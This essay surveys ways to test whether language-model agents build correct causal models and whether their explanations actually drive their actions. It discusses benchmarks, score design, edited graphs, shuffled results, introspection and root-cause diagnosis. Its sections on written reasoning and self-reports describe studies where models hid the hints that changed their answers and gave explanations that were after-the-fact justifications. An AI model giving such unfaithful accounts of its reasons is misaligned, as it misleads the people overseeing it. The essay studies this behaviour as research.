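The audit rules out only the rival models that somebody has found. It also needs the true model to recognise a rival and to produce the extra tables. An agent investigating a real system doesn't have the true model, but it can still look for a rival to its own model and run an experiment to distinguish between the two.

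Language models seem to be good at finding rival causal models and ways to test between them. Batzoglou gave them a causal model that fitted the data and asked for a different one that also fitted, along with an intervention that would tell the two apart. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 84% of problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 95%. Without being given a model to start from, Gemini had found one that fitted in only 11% of the same problems. The task was easier than an open search, since every problem was known to have a rival model.

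### What each score misses

The common scores can rank the same mistakes differently, as the crystal example shows. The table below adds a third wrong model, which has the right arrows but the wrong equation, F = 23 + 2T. This equation fits the original crystal, because 23 + 2 × 18 = 59.

| | Edge F1 | Frequency coefficients | Interventions predicted | Does radiation affect frequency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
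| Shortcut model | 0.50 | Wrong | 1 of 2 | Yes (right) |
| Gap model | 0.67 | Right | 1 of 2 | No (wrong) |
| Wrong-number model | 1.00 | Wrong | 0 of 2 | Yes (right) |

The only model that fails to predict either intervention gets a perfect edge F1. Edge F1 also weights every arrow equally, even those no one would ever act on. A score for the coefficients detects the wrong number, but if it covers only one equation, as in CausaLab, the gap model gets a perfect score.

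Replay catches all three errors here, but only because the test includes both interventions. The shortcut model would pass a test that changed only the radiation. The same thing happened in ReplaySCM: with the order hidden, 73 of GPT-5.4's 250 answers fitted every training and held-out table, but only 48 had every rule right. The other 25, about a third of the answers that passed, would fail under some intervention outside the test. Replay also does little to locate the fault, because one wrong rule can spoil the predictions for everything downstream.

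Explanations are the hardest to score because the score depends on how much detail the tester demands. "Radiation affects frequency" is true, but an agent with the shortcut model would say it for the wrong reason. The tester could expose that agent by asking how radiation affects frequency, and the agent with the wrong number by asking by how much. Even a correct explanation may be a lucky guess or a sentence repeated from a manual.

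If I could use only one score for an agent that will act on its model, I would choose replay, with interventions like those the agent is likely to make. This goes further than checking a world model written as a program against more recordings of the same kind. Edge and coefficient scores are then useful for finding out what went wrong.

### Newer models and statistical tools

Nobody seems to have rerun CausaLab or ReplaySCM with newer models or code tools. Both tests used models from early 2026 or earlier, so their percentages probably understate what current agents can do. Two related tests from November 2026 give some idea of what has changed.

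*Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) covers 27 kinds of problem with a hidden answer, one of which is causal inference. When the answer is a rule about three numbers, a program checks it on all 1,000 possible triples, so a wrong rule cannot pass by luck. Lorup also rejects any difficulty level at which a scripted shortcut succeeds more than 35% of the time. On the harder levels, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 85% of problems. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 32 of 84 at its default setting and 57 when it could reason for much longer. These figures combine all the kinds of problem that have harder levels, so they may not hold for causal inference.

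*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on a more directly causal task. The agent has to find which variables directly affect an outcome, and by how much, while every observation and experiment counts against it. Basic statistical tools substantially improved results for several model families. Advanced tools added little for models that lacked more basic skills.

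Most of the errors came from the choice of experiments. When Liu and colleagues gave a mid-tier model data from properly controlled experiments, it found the right causes in 14 of 15 simulated worlds. With the same amount of data from experiments that left the other variables free to change, it found them in nine. These uncontrolled experiments measure total effects, direct and indirect. For example, raising a crystal's radiation by 1 raises its frequency by 6, even though radiation has no direct effect on frequency. An agent that takes the 6 for a direct effect will draw the shortcut model. It could avoid this mistake by holding the temperature fixed while changing the radiation.

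The agents rarely ran controlled experiments. In worlds with linear equations, a budget 125 times larger raised the share of correct graphs from 17% to 78%, but even then only 15% of episodes included a controlled experiment. Some agents may have separated direct from indirect effects statistically, which is legitimate here because the data include every relevant variable. But Liu and colleagues found that in 80% of the linear episodes with stored observations, the agents had enough data to identify the direct causes and had not made the calculation.

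## Does the causal account an agent gives drive what it does?

An agent that has worked out the right mechanism may still act on something else. Suppose engineers install a new load balancer that sends so many users to spare capacity that extra servers do harm. Four agents each write an explanation in their notes, then correctly leave the extra servers off. In one test, a tester installs a load balancer with a weak effect on traffic, under which extra servers help. Separately, the tester keeps the strong load balancer but reverses the explanation in the notes.

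| Account | Explanation in the notes | What decides the action | Extra servers with the weak load balancer | Extra servers after the explanation is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, used | They would attract too much traffic | The explanation | On (right) | On |
| True, unused | They would attract too much traffic | A habit of distrusting new load balancers | Off (wrong) | Off |
| False, used | They respond more slowly than ordinary servers | The explanation | Off (wrong) | On |
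| False, unused | They respond more slowly than ordinary servers | An unwritten calculation of the effect on traffic | On (right) | Off |

Identifying all four agents requires two tests. The first changes the load balancer to see whether an agent's actions fit the system, and the second changes the agent's explanation to see whether its actions change as a result.

### Changing the model an agent is given

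A tester can edit the causal graph in an agent's prompt in the same way. If the arrow runs from traffic to servers, the agent should keep the extra servers on, and if the tester reverses it, the agent should switch them off. The tester also needs an edit that should change nothing, such as renaming the servers, because an agent that reacts to every edit isn't following the graph. Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, combines the two in one score:

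$$B = P(\text{action matches the new target} \mid \text{relevant edit}) - P(\text{action changes} \mid \text{irrelevant edit}).$$

An agent that responded correctly to 90% of reversed arrows but also changed its action after 40% of renamings would score 0.5.

In one of Jia's tests, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3-Max chose among six actions, and a single field in the prompt determined the right one. Given only that field, both models always chose correctly. When Jia substituted the field from a different case, GPT-5.4-mini followed it 96% of the time and Qwen3-Max 53%. But the field contained a code for the action, so the models only had to copy it. A causal graph contains no such code, so the agent has to work out what the graph implies.

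Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, edited something closer to a causal model. They studied agents that store full recordings of past successes, short lessons drawn from experience, or both. Replacing the recordings with irrelevant ones lowered success on most tasks, but corrupting the lessons usually made little difference. This was true even of a system that stored only lessons. Removing its lessons lowered success on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing their text with meaningless symbols barely lowered it. The agents evidently benefited from having some text there, whatever it contained.

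That result complicates comparisons between agents with and without a causal graph. Song and Cai found that even a correct graph sometimes helped little. When a graph does help, the tester still has to supply a false one to learn whether the agent used the graph's arrows.

An agent can also be right to ignore a bad lesson. Zhao and colleagues attribute part of their finding to tasks that the models could already do from their training, and a capable agent should disregard a string of symbols. A fairer test would reverse one arrow in an otherwise sensible causal graph, for a system where the agent had no other evidence of that arrow's direction.

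### Shuffling the results of experiments

If an agent's account rests on its own experiments, spoiling the results should change what it does next. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested this on a search for genes that affect a cell in a particular way. In each of five rounds, the agent chose 128 genes from more than 18,000 and then saw their results. In one version, the researchers shuffled the results so that each gene came with another gene's result.

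Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, replied with a similar test on a newer model. Their agent chose 100 genes in each of ten rounds from about 8,000. These are the average numbers of successful genes found:

| Test | Model | True results | Shuffled results | Genes picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.1 | about 31 |
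| Gupta and colleagues | Qwen-2-7B | 27.8 | 30.0 | about 31 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 | about 31 |
| Wainrib and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.3 | 18.4 | 11.0 |

Gupta and colleagues concluded that the agents ignored their results. The two small models were already close to chance, so their performance could not fall much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better than chance, but apparently because of its prior knowledge of biology.

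Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the true results. It found 20.4 genes without any results, slightly more than with shuffled ones. The previous version, Sonnet 4.5, gained only 1.7 genes from true results. About 45% of the genes it proposed were not in the collection, and the system replaced most of them with randomly chosen genes, so the model had less chance to show what it had learned.

The Sonnet 4.6 result is harder to interpret because the prompt also listed the most common opening letters in the names of successful genes. Related genes often have similar names, so ordinary software had already found part of the pattern for the model. Still, *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) found that several families of language models did better when they could see which genes had succeeded.

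The number of genes found is also an indirect measure, because an agent could respond to every result and gain nothing. Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026), in *Prior or Feedback?*, measured the response itself. Their agent, built on deepseek-v4-pro, had 20 attempts to choose 12 settings for training a network that predicts how waves and fluids move. They reassigned the scores among the settings it had already tried and asked for its next choice. The distance between two choices a and a′ was

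$$d(a,a') = \frac{1}{12}\left(\sum_{\text{numbers}} |a_j - a'_j| + \sum_{\text{categories}} \mathbf{1}[a_j \ne a'_j]\right),$$

with each number rescaled to run from 0 to 1. As a control, they left the scores in place and only rewrote them, for example 0.0129 as 1.29e-2. Reassigning the scores moved the next choice 0.085 further than the control did, about the same as changing one categorical setting (1/12, or 0.083). The effect was positive in all 18 runs. Chan and Mora Jimenez point out that this shows the agent uses its results, but not that it uses them sensibly.

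A test of causal conclusions could also check whether an agent bases them on its results. Suppose the agent tries the web service on equal numbers of requests with and without extra servers, and 30% of responses are slow with them and 45% without. Randomly shuffling the results between the two conditions would bring both rates to about 37.5%, so the agent should conclude that extra servers make no difference. If the two sets of results were swapped instead, it should conclude that extra servers do harm. An agent that still reported a benefit would probably be repeating the manual.

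### Asking an agent to predict itself

An account of why an agent acted implies what it would have done in other circumstances. In an example from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-3-27B described a short function that returns random whole numbers. The function's inputs were called "max" and "min", but it added "min" to a random number below "max". With "max" set to 10 and "min" to 2, it returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually said 2 to 9. One explanation is that the names misled it. If so, renaming the inputs "a" and "b" should prevent the error. After the renaming, errors fell from 26 in 30 answers to 1 in 30.

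Models have often been bad at making such predictions about themselves. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked models to change a case so that their own answer would reverse. The models could do this, but their changes were far larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest such change, they did little better if prompted to first predict their own behaviour. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were much more likely to propose changes that reversed their answers, and that these changes were mostly small.

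A model's explanations can also help others predict its answers. In a case from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave, but for different reasons. When the researchers changed the case to give the employee more education and longer service, the two models disagreed. Five other models were asked to predict a model's answer to the changed case. All five were right when they had read that model's own explanation and wrong when they had read the other model's. Across five model families, a model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its answers than another model's explanations.

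Training also helps. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on thousands of questions about whether a particular edit would change their behaviour, and found the correct answers by making each edit. The models improved on kinds of prompts that had not appeared in training.

### Does the report depend on the state it describes?

A model can predict its own states accurately even if its report doesn't come from the process it describes. Suppose a text activates one of a model's neurons, and the model then reports how active the neuron is. The model could infer the activity from the text alone. The text would then be a confounder, because it would cause both the neuron's activity and the report.

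*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) tested this by intervening on the neuron. The researchers first trained Llama-3.2-1B in the usual way, on correct reports. Its reports were then accurate on ordinary text, but when the researchers overwrote the neuron's activity, most reports did not change to match, especially for neurons in later layers. They call this "causal bypass". They then trained the model on overwritten values too, with the new value as the right answer, so that it could no longer guess the answer from the text. After this training, the reports mostly matched the neuron's activity, and they were also more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text.

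The method did not work on neurons or layers left out of training, and a single neuron's activity is much simpler than a reason for adding servers. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) studied reports about decisions. They trained Qwen3-8B to state whether removing a hint from a question would change its answer. The training labels described the model's behaviour before training, but that behaviour shifted slightly during training. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the reports matched the new behaviour 79% of the time.

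Guo and colleagues then copied activations between prompts. The changes that shifted the model's answer also tended to shift its report, with a correlation of 0.89. Some correlation is expected, because the question comes before both the answer and the report. But the correlation was only 0.53 in a model trained without a penalty for changing its behaviour, and that model's reports described its old behaviour better than its new behaviour.

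### Editing the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers have doubted since at least 2023 that this text gives the real reasons. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the early work. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that hints in a prompt could change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

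Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models in March 2026. The models acknowledged the hint at rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These rates depend on how acknowledgement is judged, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates almost 13 percentage points apart. A keyword count found an acknowledgement in about 87% of the reasoning traces but only 29% of the final answers.

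For an agent, the hint might be a colleague's note that extra servers always help. If the agent keeps the servers on because of the note but explains its choice with a causal graph, the graph may describe the service correctly but give the wrong reason for the decision.

Written reasoning can nevertheless have a strong effect on actions. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid with a key and a locked door. They combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, then made the model choose a direction immediately, so it had no chance to reason further and notice the mismatch. It gave a probability of 60–67% to the direction that matched the transplanted reasoning and 13–17% to the one it had originally chosen for that prompt.

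Okcu and colleagues found that a bare assertion was often enough to change a model's choice. When they added a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched if it had given its first choice a probability below 70%, and switched 62.5% of the time if that probability was 95% or more. The text can therefore determine the action without giving a reason for it. In the typical decision, the model's preferred direction stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, so much of what followed may have been justification. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into reasoning and checks whether the rest follows them. It links the influence of the text to the difficulty of the task.

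Some models do part of their reasoning in hidden vectors, which leaves no text to edit. Researchers can alter the vectors instead, but the result depends on how they do it. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained a model to reason this way about chess, and 61% of its moves were legal. Replacing the vectors with random noise or a single fixed vector made no measurable difference, so the model was not using their content. But replacing them with zeros cut the share of legal moves to 9%.

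In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Li, Bai and colleagues set one hidden step at a time to zero in small models. In several cases this changed 10–20% or more of the answers to arithmetic problems. Some of those changes may have come from the zeros themselves, which can evidently disrupt a network for reasons unrelated to the content they replace. The team also found that written steps mostly influenced the next step, while hidden steps often influenced later steps directly.

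### A poor reporter or a missing model?

People can ride a bicycle without being able to explain how they balance. Likewise, an agent that gives a bad explanation may have a causal model but be poor at describing it.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b are poor at reporting what their activations encode. In one of the games, the opponent chose between two moves with fixed probabilities, which the model had to infer from earlier rounds. Probes of the model's activations usually estimated hidden facts like these probabilities better than the model did when asked.

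But the models also made poor use of the information they had. Choosing the best move according to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Choosing by the estimates the models stated would also have earned more, though to a lesser extent. The prompt for these games required a single-letter answer, so a model that normally reasons in writing might have played better if allowed to do so.

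Okcu and colleagues found that reasoning did help. They measured how much value the agent lost by not taking the best action according to its own decoded beliefs:

$$R = \max_{a} \mathbb{E}[g(s_a)] - \mathbb{E}[g(s_{\text{chosen}})].$$

Here s_a is the state that action a leads to, g is the value the agent seems to place on a state, and the averages are over the states the agent might think it is in. Reasoning reduced R from 0.47 to 0.27. These figures are rough because the researchers inferred g from the agent's choices, and the inferred values predicted only 45% of new choices after reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction but chose that direction anyway.

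*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tests for the same gap without probes. It has Gemma2 27B calculate a score for every available action, then checks whether the model takes the highest-scoring one.

An agent may explain its actions badly because it lacks a causal model or because it has one and reports it poorly. To tell which, a tester should score the agent's actions under new interventions, such as the strong and weak load balancers, and ignore its explanations. If the agent gets these and similar cases right, it probably has the model.

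If the commands are wrong, the tester can ask for predictions. If the agent correctly predicts that, with extra servers, 42% of responses will be slow under the strong load balancer and 34% under the weak one, it can work out the effects, so the fault is in how it chooses commands. If the predictions are wrong as well, the causal model may still be in the network, and the tester could look for it there with interchange interventions.

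## How can an agent's causal claims be checked when nobody knows the true structure?

ACED's evaluators could score every answer because a program had generated and stored the greenhouse's equations. Nobody has such equations for a working web service. Suppose the log-trained agent, which has no record of traffic, reports that extra servers raise the share of slow responses from 30% to 42%. We know they actually lower it by 15 percentage points, but only because we invented the service, and engineers running a real one would have no known answer to check the agent's claim against.

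Engineers can't be sure that the agent is using the right variables. "Traffic" could mean users, requests or bytes. If a thousand small requests and one huge upload affect response times differently, increasing "traffic" has no single effect on them. Several causal graphs may also fit the same records. For example, the records fit an arrow from traffic to servers as well as one from servers to traffic. Engineers can still look for evidence that would contradict the agent's claim. None of the checks below can prove a causal model right, but each catches certain errors.

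### Independences and placebos

A causal graph usually implies that some variables are independent, and the records may show that they are not. Suppose the agent did have traffic figures and claimed that traffic slows responses only by triggering extra servers. Then, whenever extra servers are running, responses should be slow equally often in heavy and light traffic. If the records show that 50% of those responses are slow in heavy traffic and 10% in light traffic, the graph is wrong. But a graph that links every pair of variables implies no independences, so an agent can always avoid failing this check by adding arrows. When traffic is unrecorded, the logs contain only servers and response speed, and the check cannot test an arrow between them.

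A placebo outcome is something that the treatment cannot affect but a hidden common cause could. Suppose customers pay through an outside company whose computers have nothing to do with the extra servers. In heavy traffic 40% of payments are slow, and in light traffic 10%. The engineers don't know these rates, but they can compare payments made with and without extra servers running. The shares of slow payments are

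$$0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.34 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.16.$$

Anyone who attributes a 12-point rise in slow responses to the extra servers must, by the same reasoning, attribute an 18-point rise in slow payments to them. If the servers can't affect payments, something else must be varying with the servers.

Engineers can also keep the outcome and substitute a placebo treatment, such as an alert email that the system sends mostly in heavy traffic. If the email seems to slow responses, the method is picking up a common cause. The placebo has to depend on the same hidden causes as the real treatment. Some software instead shuffles the treatment column at random, which also breaks its link with traffic. The apparent effect then vanishes whether or not traffic distorted the original estimate, so shuffling can reveal faulty code but not a confounder.

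### How strong would the hidden cause have to be?

Sensitivity analysis asks how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. Let δ be how much more common heavy traffic is when extra servers are running, and γ how much heavy traffic raises the chance of a slow response. If γ is the same with and without extra servers, then

$$\text{observed difference} = \text{true effect} + \gamma\delta.$$

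The observed difference is 0.12, so the apparent harm disappears if γδ = 0.12. The table gives the true effect of extra servers, in percentage points, for different strengths of the confounder.

| | γ = 10 points | γ = 30 points | γ = 45 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 20 points | +10 | +6 | +3 |
| δ = 40 points | +8 | 0 | −6 |
| δ = 60 points | +6 | −6 | −15 |

The bottom right cell matches the real service, where γ is 40 points with extra servers and 50 without. The engineers can't tell which cell describes their service, but they know the rule switches on servers mostly in heavy traffic, so they should doubt the top row. If they set no limit on the hidden cause, the logs are consistent with any effect from −44 to +56 points, because they see each request's outcome under only one setting.

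The placebo outcome helps narrow this down. If whatever causes the 18-point gap in payments slows the web service even two-thirds as much as it slows payments, that would account for all 12 points of apparent harm.

This calculation assumes the hidden variable is a common cause. Under the new load balancer, extra servers attract traffic and cause a 12-point rise in slow responses. They also raise slow payments from 16% to 34% by bringing in more customers. Payments are therefore a valid placebo only if the servers don't attract traffic, and we can't determine that from the logs.

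### Predictions and trials

An experiment that switches the servers at random would distinguish the two cases:

| | Slow responses, servers on / off | Slow payments, servers on / off |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic drives the servers | 30% / 45% | 25% / 25% |
| Servers attract traffic | 42% / 30% | 34% / 16% |

An agent that can't see traffic could not calculate the 30% and 45% in advance, but it could predict that the gap in payments will close if traffic drives the servers. It should record this prediction, and how confident it is, before the experiment, because it could probably explain any result afterwards. *SciPredict*, which tests forecasts of scientific experiments, concludes that models need both better predictions and a better sense of when their predictions are reliable. A forecast can be correct even when the mechanism behind it is wrong, as in the example of the crystal and the shortcut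 model.

When nobody can experiment, a tester can check the agent's method on a question that a randomised trial has already answered. The tester gives the agent only non-randomised records and compares its estimate with the trial's. The economist Robert LaLonde did this in 1986 for a US job-training programme, and many standard statistical methods failed to reproduce the trial's result. A method that passes deserves some trust on similar questions, though two errors may have cancelled out, and the trial's average may not hold for other people or other years. LaLonde's example is also now in textbooks, so a language model may have been trained on the answer.

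### Published research as an answer key

Most tests on real data take their reference answers from published studies. *CauSciBench*, which Acharya, Zhang and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, has more than 300 questions from research papers, textbook examples and simulated scenarios. For the questions from research papers, the team reproduced the original analysis code in Python, when they could obtain it, to get a reference value.

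One question is how education affects earnings, using data from a 1993 study by David Card. Card compared men who lived in counties with and without a four-year college, assuming that a nearby college affects earnings only through education. The reference answer is 0.132, which means that an extra year of education raises wages by about 14%. An agent's estimate counts as correct if it is within 5% of the reference, or between 0.125 and 0.139. But the study's standard error is 0.049, so its data are compatible with anything from about 0.04 to 0.23. The score measures whether the agent made the same choices as Card, so an agent with a better method could fail.

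These are scores out of 100 on the questions from research papers:

| | Method | Treatment | Outcome | Control variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 18 | 84 | 93 | 49 |
| GPT-4o | 47 | 78 | 95 | 49 |
| GPT-5-mini | 54 | 79 | 95 | 55 |
| o3 | 65 | 83 | 95 | 52 |

The models usually understood what the question was about. They did much worse at choosing a method, often defaulting to ordinary regression, and at choosing which other variables to adjust for. A causal graph matters most for these choices, since an analyst should adjust for traffic when it is a confounder but not when the servers cause it. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, 2026) also finds that the difficulty lies more in the details of research design than in computation.

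GPT-5-mini's method score averaged 54 on research papers but 82 on both textbook examples and simulated scenarios. Memorization might explain the textbook score, but not the score on simulated data. Acharya and colleagues attribute the gap to real research having more variables, messier data and more complex designs. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. *Causal AI Scientist*, an agent tested on the same questions, checks its chosen method's assumptions against the data and can switch to another method. These checks should catch some bad choices, but no diagnostic could confirm Card's assumption that colleges affect earnings only through education.

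*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a description of a policy, such as a tax cut, but no data. The model has to design a study of the policy's effects, including the variables, the assumptions and the tests of those assumptions. Language-model agents extracted the reference designs from 744 published studies, and four experts with graduate training reviewed the designs. To reduce the chance that models recall the studies, the main results use only the 74 published in 2025.

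GPT-5.1 had the highest score of the 12 models, 0.578 out of 1. It chose the same type of method as the published study 49.3% of the time. Of the 74 studies, 42 used difference-in-differences, which compares how places with and without the policy changed over time. A program that always chose that method would match the published study 57% of the time, more often than any of the 12 models. However, a model that chose a different method may still have proposed a good study. Two language models largely agreed on what design each paper used, but this shows only that the answer key describes the papers accurately.

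Shi and colleagues also built a team of agents that proposes a design, invents data for it, runs the analysis and criticises the result. This raised GPT-5.1's score to 0.665. Because the invented data already contain plausible effects, the run can show that a design doesn't work in practice, but it can't refute the hypothesis behind it.

Testing only on recent papers gives limited protection against recall, because economists often circulate drafts years before publication. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) argues that models have memorised the most popular collections of causal graphs, and recommends tests built from research that appeared after a model's training. Like tests built from fresh news, these would need constant replacement.

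### When experts disagree with the paper

*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) includes a case where the published answer is in doubt. The researchers gave language models real data on Dutch research grants and asked whether the data showed bias in favour of men. By the researchers' account, every model they tried got it wrong, either attributing the difference in success rates to gender or invoking Simpson's paradox, in which a trend reverses within subgroups. Their own analysis found no statistical evidence of bias within any discipline. But the data come from a paper titled "Gender contributes to personal research funding success in the Netherlands", so some of the models would have been marked right if the test's answers had come from published papers.

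For their main test, Du and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating the data. They wrote 75 questions about common errors in causal analysis, with 75 datasets. GPT-4o graded the answers against detailed rubrics. On a sample of 150 answers, its grades differed from those of three statistics students by an average of 11% of the available marks. The best of ten models, o4-mini, scored 43% when it could write code and 41% when it could not. On the hardest questions, which gave no hint of the likely error, being able to write code raised its score from 18% to 33%.

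They also ran a check that needs no answer key. They gave three models data on a drink's health effects and changed only its name:

| Name of drink | Effect in the data | GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthPlus | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial |
| UltraSugar | Beneficial | Harmful | Beneficial |
| HealthPlus | Harmful | Beneficial | Beneficial |
| UltraSugar | Harmful | Harmful | Beneficial |

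Two models' answers changed with the name but not with the data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers changed with neither, so it would pass a test that only changed the name, even though it was right just half the time. Changing the name is therefore informative only if the test also changes the data. The table shows single examples from old models, so it illustrates the check better than it measures current agents.

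### Finding what broke

When software fails, engineers look for the root cause, the original fault that led to the symptoms they can see. *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collects 335 failures from a telecom database, a bank and an online market, with 68 gigabytes of logs and measurements. An agent has to identify which component failed, when it failed, why it failed, or a combination of these. It gets a point only if everything requested is correct.

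The reference answers came from the records of an annual competition. Three engineers checked whether the data supported each recorded cause, and the researchers dropped 77 of 412 failures because data was missing, no cause was visible, or the data pointed to a different cause. This filtering makes the remaining answers more trustworthy, but it also removes the failures that experts couldn't explain, where an agent's help would be most valuable.

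The best agent in the original test, which used Claude 3.5, solved 11.3% of the cases. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent design with five other models in *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* These models solved between 3.9% (Claude Sonnet 4) and 12.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of the cases. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.5 to look for errors in all 1,675 runs, and checked its classifications themselves. The agent misinterpreted data in 71.2% of runs, failed to examine a relevant component or measurement in 63.9%, and took a symptom for the cause in 39.9%. An agent would make this last mistake if it blamed heavy traffic for the slow responses under the new load balancer.

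Warning Claude Sonnet 4 about these errors barely helped. It acknowledged the warnings and then misread the data as before. Kim and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the agent's design, because all five models made the same errors. I'm not convinced, since the models could share a weakness. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* page lists 34.9% for the later Claude Opus 4.6, though a better agent design may explain some of that gain. Frontier models still scored below 50% in May 2026 on the different set of failures in Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026).

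Engineers can also create a known answer by breaking a system on purpose. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 500 such failures and traced each one forward from the fault to the symptom. On average, 11 models found the exact set of root causes in 20.7% of cases. They named at least one correct service in 76.0% of cases, but connected it to the symptom by a verified causal path in only 61.5%. So about a fifth of the diagnoses that named a correct service lacked a correct explanation of how the fault caused the symptom. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a similar result for programming agents, in which up to 23.2% of a model's successful repairs came from a chaotic or unverified process.

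Engineers who deliberately inject a fault into a system are intervening on it, so they know what caused the resulting failure and can check an agent's diagnosis against it. But they can only inject faults they have thought of, and an agent that diagnoses those well may still miss an unfamiliar one.

### Causes inside a simulated society

In a simulator, researchers can rerun the same events with one thing changed. *CAMO* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this to find causes in simulated societies of language-model agents. It uses background texts to propose causes for an outcome, such as polarised opinions. It keeps the factors that help predict the outcome in the simulation's records, then runs a causal discovery algorithm. Where the direction of a causal link is still unclear, it runs the simulation in pairs, changing one factor and keeping all other randomness fixed.

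Yu and colleagues tested CAMO on a simulated delivery platform they built around a known causal graph. With DeepSeek-V3.2, CAMO found every true arrow and added one false one, for an F1 of 0.96. The classical algorithm PC, using only the records, scored 0.26. In a separate comparison with GPT-5 mini, leaving out the paired runs raised the number of errors in the graph from 5 to 10, and leaving out the hypotheses from background texts raised it to 23.

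CAMO was tested on Smallville and AgentSociety, two simulated societies with no known causal graph, by checking whether the interventions it ranked highest changed the outcome. On average, three of its top five did, whether the outcome was coordination in Smallville or polarisation or the spread of inflammatory messages in AgentSociety.

Those results are about the simulators. Yu and colleagues matched the delivery platform to statistics from a real company, Meituan, but matching statistics does not establish which variable causes which. Programmers could build two simulators of the web service that both reproduced its logs, one in which traffic drives the servers and one in which servers attract traffic. CAMO could correctly identify the causal direction in each, and its paired runs would confirm both answers, but only one would be true of the real service.

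Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not transfer beyond the simulator. Applying them to people calls for extra caution because the inhabitants of AgentSociety are language models that were probably trained on many texts about polarisation and may behave as those texts say people do. If CAMO finds that some change reduces polarisation among them, a trial would still have to show that it works with real people.
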